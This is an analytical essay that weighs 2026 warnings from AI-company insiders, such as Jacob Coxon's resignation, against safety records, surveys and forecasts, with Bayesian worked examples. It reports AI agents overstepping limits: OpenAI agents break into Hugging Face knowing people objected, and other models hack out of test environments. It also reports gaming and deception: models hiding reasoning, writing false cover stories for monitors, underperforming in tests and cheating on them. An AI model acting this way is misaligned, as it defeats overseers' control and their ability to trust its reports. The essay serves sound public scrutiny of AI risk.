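# Weighing insiders' warnings of AI catastrophe against verifiable safety records

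## What insiders say and what safety records show

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some of their researchers say publicly that the technology could cause human extinction, while the companies say they are managing the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that three Anthropic researchers gave such warnings within days of each other in September 2026, including Jacob Coxon, who did so when resigning. An insider warning is a public statement of this kind by someone who works, or recently worked, at such a company. A safety claim is a company's statement about how dangerous its systems are or how well it controls them.

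Outsiders are badly placed to weigh insiders' warnings against companies' claims. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, point out that developers know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and that much of this never becomes public. The leading companies also run models internally that are more capable than anything the public can use. Universities can't build their own copies to check, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what insiders say, what companies claim, and whatever records the companies or their visitors publish.

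Insiders who warn of catastrophe mostly fear loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, uses a wider definition that includes cases where people passively hand over control and have no clear way to get it back. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, uses the phrase more loosely, applying it to single programs that overstep their approved limits. A United Nations panel called such events an early warning of loss of human control. News coverage often uses the phrase loosely too, which can obscure the large difference between a program that exceeds its limits for a weekend before engineers shut it down and one that nobody can shut down.

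These programs are AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. They may create files, act on the web or pass parts of the job to other agents. A transcript is the record of one agent's run, including its actions and often its written reasoning. Transcripts can contain answers to questions that the damage alone leaves open. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, NPR (2026) reported that the transcripts indicated the agents understood that people did not want them to do this.

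### Five kinds of record

Besides transcripts, five kinds of document can test a safety claim. The claims in the right-hand column are invented examples.

| Record | What it contains | A claim it could confirm or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report | A published account of tests of what a model can do or tends to do | "This model cannot break into a well-defended network without human help." |
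| Risk report | A company's written argument, with evidence, that the danger from its current models is at a stated level | "Our estimate of the risk covers every way we use the model inside the company." |
| Incident post-mortem | An account, written after a failure, of what happened, when staff noticed, why safeguards failed and what the company changed | "We noticed the intrusion within an hour." |
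| Permission log | A list of which people, programs or agents held access to which systems, with the dates on which access began and ended | "The agent never held a password for the customer database." |
| Rollback log | A list of what staff stopped, undid, deleted or rebuilt after a problem, and when | "We shut down every affected agent before we restarted training." |

Some of these records are easier for a company to slant than others. Whoever writes an evaluation report, a risk report or a post-mortem chooses what to include. Permission and rollback logs build up entry by entry as staff and software work, so they are harder to slant afterwards. They are also more sensitive. A complete permission log would help an intruder, which gives a company a legitimate reason to show it to an inspector without publishing it.

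Bouke's review gives some idea of how much the published accounts leave out. It covers 22 incident reports and 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026, and tries to classify each attempt by an agent as ending in approved completion, a safe stop, an escape from the permitted scope, or continuation. In five of the incidents, the published account did not say whether the agent stopped, and none of the 102 evaluations reported everything this classification needs. The available information pointed as much to the agent's surroundings as to the model. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the system around the agent allowed the forbidden action to take effect. Somebody has to find out who left that access open and since when, which a permission log might show but a test of the model alone will not.

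Even complete and accurate records cannot test a vague claim. "We have strong safeguards" is compatible with almost any set of records, whereas timestamps could disprove "a member of staff reviews every alert within 24 hours". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers most of what companies currently say about loss of control too general to verify or disprove. She concludes that, for now, outside investigators should put more effort into producing and publishing new evidence than into verifying companies' claims. There is a related gap in auditing, which measures an organisation against a standard. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether AI companies keep to their own safety frameworks.

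Third-party verification means that people who neither work for a company nor answer to it check its safety claims. Three organisations that do some of this work recur in the events of 2026:

- METR, a nonprofit, measures what the most advanced AI agents can do and looks for signs that the companies building them could lose control of them. It takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a significant amount of free use of their models.
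- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI systems purposefully acting against their developers. It also advises some of those developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* makes clear.
- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's Cabinet Office, researches the risks of advanced AI for governments and tests leading models before and after release.

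None of these evaluators can test a model without the company's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even the government body has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. An evaluator that relies on goodwill has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, which is worth bearing in mind when an evaluation is favourable.

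### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes's rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the size of the step from an old belief to a new one. It is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance that something is true is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the belief before the evidence arrives and the posterior odds the belief after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take someone who puts a 10% chance on a hypothesis and then meets evidence three times as probable if the hypothesis is true:

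1:9 × 3 = 3:9 = 1:3, or a 25% chance

So fairly good evidence raises confidence in the hypothesis from 10% to 25%, but the hypothesis is still probably false.

If evidence is equally probable whether or not a belief is true, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the belief, however dramatic it sounds. For example, a careful company and a careless one would both issue a press release calling safety their top priority. Warnings can be weak evidence for the same reason. Among thousands of employees at companies that attract people who worry about AI, a few would probably predict catastrophe whether or not it was likely, so one such prediction alone has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The ratio is higher when the insider says something that would be hard to explain if the danger were small, such as a specific account of a test result that the company then fails to rebut.

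Several warnings provide less evidence when they share a source than when they are independent. Three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 8. If the three speakers work on the same corridor and have read the same internal memo, the combined ratio is closer to 2, because the memo made the second and third warnings likely whether or not it was right.

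The same arithmetic applies to safety records, where an alarm from a weak test can be much stronger evidence than a clean result. Suppose a test catches a dangerous tendency 30% of the time when a model has it, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the model does not. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 30/5, or 6, and raises the probability that the model has the tendency from 50% to 86%. A clean result has a ratio of 70/95, or about 0.74, and lowers the probability from 50% to only 42%.

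Those percentages are made up, but real tests have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, a problem known as evaluation awareness, and that some have underperformed during tests in experiments. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, its clean result doesn't show how it would behave elsewhere. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds this difficulty across the existing studies. It scored them on whether they measured what they set out to measure and whether the results would carry over to real conditions, and judged the plausibility of loss of control to be weak. It attributes that judgement to immature testing and warns against reading it as a finding that the risk is low.

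Nobody can measure the likelihood ratio of a resignation letter, and one sensible person may estimate it at 1.2 and another at 4. Bayes' rule is still useful because it makes them argue about how likely the letter would have been if its author were wrong.

### Long-run danger and present conduct

Public argument about AI companies often conflates two questions: whether AI systems much more capable than today's will escape human control, and whether a given company is doing what it says it does. The answer to one does not settle the other. A company could keep every promise it has made and still be on the way to building something nobody can control, or it could mislead the public about a technology that later turns out to be manageable.

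Insiders' warnings are mostly about long-run danger, while safety records mostly cover present conduct. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly backed Coxon's warning in September 2026. He also said, as Common Dreams reported, that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and he cited Anthropic's own risk report. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, that emerges once AI systems start to build their own successors. These views are consistent, so critics who take his warning as an admission that current models are about to kill people misread him, as do defenders who cite the risk report to rebut it.

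In a letter that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited before a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The Institute also believes, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even spotless permission logs from every AI company would give the Institute no reason to withdraw either statement, because they would show only that current controls work on current models.

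The two questions are still related, because a company's failure to control its present agents gives some reason to doubt that it will control stronger ones. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote after the Hugging Face intrusion that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers still do not know how to prevent one. If she is right, the intrusion should have changed insiders' view of the long run less than it changed everyone else's. It also raises a question about present conduct that records can answer, which is what precautions OpenAI had taken against an incident its own field expected.

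Some warnings are also accusations about what companies are doing now. In a passage that PBS quoted, Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". No log could settle that charge as worded, because people can agree on every fact about what the companies do and still disagree about whether it amounts to gambling. If the allegation were instead that a company switched off a particular monitor in a particular week, an inspector with the permission log could probably resolve it in an afternoon.

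## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026

Coxon made the "gambling" charge in a seven-post thread on X on 8 September 2026, the day he left Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. The blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that the first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's similar message on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million.

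### What Coxon, Hubinger and Marks said

The thread makes several kinds of claim, which need different evidence. Some are about what colleagues think. Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately". Others are forecasts, such as that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He also thought that many OpenAI staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood it but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He wrote that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

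That same night, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about what staff believe. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what else he said. In his view, researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. He pointed to models from more than one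 developer that had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to.

The news site Zeteo listed nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had warned about the dangers of AI within 72 hours. Six of them still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### The staff letter, Amodei's essay and the November report

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several AI companies made their worries public in a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It urges the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures a day later and noted endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Simon Willison, a programmer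 who writes about AI, gives a later count of 1,324 and names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

The number of signatures is impressive, but they are hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% could sign that as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. Signing was also easy once both employers had endorsed it.

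On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons why he wants AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. The first is that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the intrusion into Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

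His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
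3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

According to paddo, Amodei told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They agree about the danger but propose different remedies. Coxon was prepared to ban capability improvements for a time and did not think a private company should be taking this gamble at all, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, goes further on regulation and proposes legislation that would include audits and limits on how fast AI improves itself. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

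The next warnings were more specific but came from unnamed sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen of them. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

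An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the models have been hard to contain.

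Nobody outside Axios can tell which of the two dozen sources ran the tests and which only heard about them. But an inspector with access to the transcripts could count any false cover stories, which would be easier than checking anything in Coxon's thread.

### Five questions to put to the warning

An outsider can ask whether the person giving a warning like Coxon's is sincere, had access to the relevant facts, is competent to judge this particular point, and is independent of the other people who say the same, and whether the claim is specific enough to check. Each answer could reveal a way the warning might have arisen even if the danger were small.

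The evidence suggests that Coxon was sincere. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he left after four months with no shares, because employees' shares vest (become theirs to keep) after six. If he had wanted to profit from talking up Anthropic, he would have waited two more months. He does have some financial interest, because he still holds equity in OpenAI and would gain from anything that raised the value of AI companies. But he accused OpenAI by name of acting irresponsibly and floated a ban that would presumably hurt its business. According to paddo, sceptics also noticed that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. That is good evidence that he planned the launch, but it doesn't count against his sincerity, because people also plan launches for things they believe in.

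A researcher's decision to give up his shares is evidence that he is sincere, but it does not show whether he is right, because one who is honestly mistaken would give them up just as readily.

Whether Coxon had the relevant access depends on which facts are in question. He was well placed to know what his colleagues believed and how the models behaved. He told Axios, for example, that models' awareness of being tested had become a daily fact of working with them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy. Yet Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think.

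He had seen much less of how Anthropic handles safety, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would make it cut corners later, perhaps by skipping steps in the oversight process. His admission that he had seen no such compromise makes him more believable, since somebody out to damage Anthropic would have left it out. It also means that his charge of irresponsibility, as it applies to Anthropic, was an objection to its decision to race at all and a prediction of where that would lead, since he had no particular lapse to report.

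Several critics instead objected to how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a reply reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), was surprised that Coxon could be so definite after "six weeks on the job". Coxon says he was there for four months, and Marcus suspects that the false claims about his tenure came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. The exact length matters little, because Coxon had already spent more than two years at OpenAI, and more senior Anthropic employees confirmed what he said about their beliefs.

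Three years of pretraining research qualify someone to say how quickly models are improving. Whether AI could kill everyone also depends on how hard it is to make and spread a biological weapon, how governments would respond to an attack, and many other things that pretraining researchers have no special knowledge of. Nobody is an expert in human extinction, but Hubinger and Marks are closer to the question because they work on alignment and oversight.

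Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, recommends distinguishing between reporting an experiment, extrapolating a trend and expressing a personal probability. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a loose personal probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. That statement requires no forecasting, because it describes the current state of work he leads. He would know if there were a plan, and it is hard to see why he would deny having one just before his employer sold shares to the public. His statement about the plan got far less attention than the percentage, but it probably deserves more weight than anything else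 insiders said that week.

The warning is weakest on independence. While still at school, Coxon came across *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence (*Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us*, 2026). Many of his colleagues have read the same book. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes AI safety as a very small world. Marks's remark about seniority is similarly ambiguous. Senior staff may be more worried because they see more, or because people who already feared AI joined these companies early and have had time to rise.

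A change of mind would be better evidence than a belief someone brought to the job, because something must have caused the change. Amodei describes such a change in his essay. He writes that slowing AI down made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment, but that events of the past few months persuaded him otherwise. This is still ambiguous evidence, because Anthropic had also moved into the lead by then, as Karpf observes, and a leader has less to lose from a rule that slows everyone.

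Coxon's thread is weakest on specificity. In the *Fortune* commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that he named no project to shut down and produced no emails or screenshots of leaders ignoring a warning. She quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed no non-public information about its practices. She also suggests that the vagueness may make it easier for colleagues to speak up if they do not want to carry the burden of proof. That is a reason to be glad he posted, but it still leaves outsiders with nothing to check. Insiders can be more specific, as OpenAI staff have been in complaints that included names, dates and documents.

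One of Coxon's claims was specific enough to test. He said that people who build AI privately believe it could kill everyone, and within days several of them confirmed under their own names that they believed this.

### The critics and the replies

The most popular explanation was that these warnings were advertising, because a product clever enough to wipe out humanity would presumably be clever enough to do useful work for customers. The timing also looked suspicious, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios found that many people read Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing".

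In the blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander (2026) argues against this theory. He says that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried, citing a survey of mostly academic researchers as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists usually credited with inventing modern deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and is not worried. Alexander also shows that the people now giving the warnings gave them before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Amodei was already debating whether superintelligence might destroy humanity, though he had no job in technology and Anthropic would not be founded for another eight years.

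This rules out the marketing theory, at least as an account of what these individuals believe. The theory fits Coxon especially badly, given the shares. It also conflicts with another hostile account, by the computer scientist Cal Newport. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accuses the companies of acting against their market interest, because they could drop their most dangerous work with almost no effect on projected revenue. He blames a quasi-religious faith that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right about their motives, their warnings are sincere.

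Marcus makes a version of the complaint that does not depend on anyone's motives. He thinks a decade of doom talk has made the AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more every time somebody predicts the end of the world. He may well be right, but true warnings would attract investors too, so the effect on funding does not show whether the warnings are true.

A more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which a company talks up the danger so that governments will write rules that suit it and burden its rivals. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks every one of Amodei's proposals happens to benefit Anthropic, which already does the kind of testing it wants governments to require of everyone. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Alexander again responds with dates, noting that in 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei was already talking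 about an AI arms race and hoping organisations could learn to cooperate. Amodei hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body like NATO.

That answers the accusation that Amodei invented the danger to get the rules, but not Karpf's narrower point that a sincere man may draft rules in his own favour without noticing. The objection is still a reason to read the details of Amodei's plan suspiciously, but it has little to do with how dangerous AI is. It does not apply at all to Coxon, who had left the company and wanted something Amodei rejects.

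The most damaging objection is that the insiders share a subculture. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, recommends treating the people at the frontier of AI as fringe activists who are sometimes right and often wrong. He argues that they live in an echo chamber and have a record of false alarms. In 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, though it was weak by today's standards. Alexander would reply that outsiders are worried too, which is a fair answer to the suggestion that only people inside the bubble believe in the danger. But he also writes, in Amodei's defence, that Amodei was anxious to the point of paranoia at OpenAI and constantly insisted that their work was too dangerous to release.

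The same facts that clear Amodei of marketing also make his warning weaker evidence, because someone who is always alarmed would have been alarmed in 2026 whatever the models were doing. That doesn't mean he is wrong now, but outsiders need other evidence to judge whether the danger is real.

Several critics also object that nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone. Marcus has never seen a sophisticated account of how superintelligence plus a motive would lead to human extinction. Sharp considers some possibilities and argues that biological weapons are difficult to make, that launching nuclear missiles takes the cooperation of several people, and that banks keep offline backups.

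Those who warn of catastrophe have only partly answered the objection that they don't explain how AI would kill everyone. Amodei's botnet scenario includes a mechanism, a date range and a cost, but it ends in a very expensive disaster, not extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote in a passage quoted by Axios that without better alignment he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence, and that then "most people could die". He identifies what would go wrong but doesn't explain how it would lead to those deaths. Some people defend this gap by saying that nobody can predict the moves of a much stronger opponent, only that the opponent will win. This is reasonable, but it assumes that such an opponent will exist and will be opposed to us, which is most of what the two sides disagree about. The objection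 therefore stands against the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030. It is much weaker against the claim that the companies may lose control of their systems, since on a small scale they already have.

Newport accepts this, but he thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of agent, which has hacking tools and few safety checks, uses a model with its guardrails removed, and runs for days without supervision. He argues that ordinary coding agents are harmless by comparison, so the companies should simply stop building the dangerous kind. He also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, because their abilities are too uneven.

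His description fits the summer's incidents, and a permission log could confirm or refute it for any one of them. It fits less well with what has come out since. Mills's sources trace the trouble to the way companies train their models, which rewards passing tests and so also rewards cheating on them. Taking away the hacking tools would not change that. An Anthropic mathematician has also now used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. A system that can do that may still be hopeless at other things, but the view that language models are too limited to worry about is harder to defend than it was in September.

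*AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) is the angriest of the critiques and in places the least careful. Karl Bode, a journalist, says Coxon believes that software will gain full human-level awareness and destroy humanity, and answers that software is nowhere near awareness. Coxon's thread does not claim this, and the danger he describes does not require awareness, because a program can break into a power station without it. Bode also argues that apocalyptic headlines distract from American regulators who no longer function. Davila Montenegro replies to such complaints that protecting people today is compatible with investigating severe future risks. That is true in principle, but newspapers have limited space, and Bode may be right about how they used it that week. Either way, his complaint is about priorities and has no bearing on the probability of a catastrophe.

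### How far one resignation should move a belief

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much of the evidence remains after these discounts. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff. If its technology is heading for catastrophe, staff see alarming things at work, and each has a 0.001 chance of resigning in public alarm in a given year. If it is not, the chance is 0.0002, because a few people would be alarmed anyway.

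For any one employee, then, a resignation is five times as likely if the danger is real. But outsiders did not pick an employee in advance and watch what he did. They heard about whoever resigned, out of 5,000 people who might have:

P(at least one resignation, if the danger is real) = 1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99%

P(at least one resignation, if it is not) = 1 − 0.9998^5000 ≈ 63%

likelihood ratio = 99/63 ≈ 1.6

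An outsider who started at 10% should move to odds of 1.6 to 9, or about 15%. The fivefold difference mostly disappears because someone at a company of that size would probably resign in alarm either way. With the same rates and only 500 staff, the ratio would be about 4.1, raising the belief to 31%.

The result depends heavily on the lower rate, which is what people like Sharp and Alexander really disagree about. If alarmed resignations were very rare at companies with nothing to be alarmed about, say 0.00002 per employee, the ratio would be above 10 and the outsider would end up at 54%. However, paddo notes that safety researchers have been resigning with this message for two years. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a similar message in February 2026, and each such departure makes another less surprising.

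More resignations would quickly change the assessment, provided each person decided independently. The table again uses 5,000 staff and the original two rates.

| What the outsider learns | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person resigned in alarm | 99% | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |
| At least two did | 96% | 26% | 3.6 | 29% |
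| At least three did | 88% | 8% | 10.9 | 55% |
| Exactly one did | 3% | 37% | 0.09 | 1% |

In the last row, the outsider knows that one person resigned and the other 4,999 did not. The outsider's belief should then fall, though this may look wrong, because on these assumptions a company heading for catastrophe would lose about five people a year in this way. The silence of those who stay is therefore evidence too, but in practice it is hard to interpret, since staff can be alarmed and stay, as Hubinger and Marks did, and many are presumably waiting for their shares to vest.

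But people influence each other's decisions to resign. Suppose one resignation sometimes leads to others until at least three people have left, and that this is equally likely whether or not the danger is real. If it happens 10% of the time, the ratio for "at least three" drops from 10.9 to 6.5, and the outsider's final estimate is 42% instead of 55%. If it happens half the time, the ratio is 2.6 and the estimate is 23%. If it always happens, the additional resignations add no evidence and the estimate is 15% again.

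The warnings of September 2026 were close to that end of the range. Most of the people on Zeteo's list were replying to Coxon or joining a discussion he had started, and they did so within three days. They had also all lived through the same summer. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments. Outsiders can read the announcements themselves and should not count them again each time an employee mentions them.

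A company could find out more by polling all its staff anonymously and publishing the results, since a poll would include people who are not alarmed. It would also help to ask them when they first became worried and whether anything they had seen at work had changed their estimate.

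## Surveys and scored forecasts from people outside the companies

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led four polls of this kind since 2016 among AI researchers in general, most of whom work outside the leading companies. Alexander cites the latest, from 2024, against the marketing theory. For that survey, Grace and her colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Over half of them gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

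*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. Like the staff letter of July 2026, this result reveals little about how likely the respondents think a catastrophe is.

### How wording and non-response affect the survey

Grace explains her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 survey, which she describes as very similar to the others. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (about 15%) took part. Each got one of three versions of the extinction question at random. The median answer was 5% for future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment, 5% for the same question with "within the next 100 years" added, and 10% for human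 inability to control AI causing the same outcome. The 10% is inconsistent with the 5%, since losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction. Different people answered each version, so no individual made the mistake, but it shows how rough the numbers are.

The share of respondents who gave at least 10% also depended on the question, ranging from 38% to 51% in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). A headline could therefore accurately say either "half of AI researchers" or "fewer than four in ten".

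"Disempowerment" also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Grace concedes that many respondents may have had such futures in mind, because AI researchers often seem more concerned about outcomes other than extinction. The survey can't corroborate Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, because that estimate concerns a narrower outcome and a much shorter period.

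Wording had a far larger effect in a separate study of the general public. When researchers gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that her respondents are confused in this way. Someone who meant one in a million would probably round to 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave 10% or more. I find no good reason to think a conference author who writes 20% believes the risk is close to zero, though the exact figure may not be very informative.

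Non-response is harder to dismiss, since 85% of the people Grace's team contacted did not take part. Suppose half of those who reply give at least 10%, and worried researchers are *r* times as likely to reply as unworried ones. Then:

true share of worried researchers = 1 / (1 + *r*)

If worried researchers are twice as likely to reply, the true share is 33%. For it to be 10%, they would have to be nine times as likely, which Grace's checks make implausible. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. Those who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. A modest bias would not be surprising, though, so a reasonable estimate of the true share is between a third and a half.

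Selection can skew answers much more when people choose to attend an event because of its subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median answer of about 50% to a version of Grace's question before the event. Some of the difference from Grace's 5% may come from different wording and from offering ranges instead of a blank box.

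Conference authors also may not be the right experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. In Grace's data, however, those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

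The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, tried to get more careful answers than a questionnaire allows. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament with 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions a year or two ahead. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts.

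Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so the Institute rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate guesses about what other participants would predict. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports the median forecasts. In these forecasts, "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain alive.

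| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI specialists thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their estimate was still far below Hubinger's. The forecasts are also old, since they closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

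Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical problem, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would fight back. The other side replied that an AI system could use many different methods, might improve itself until it had new ones, and might need to succeed only once.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, despite rewards for persuasion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, because they could not be proved wrong for decades. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

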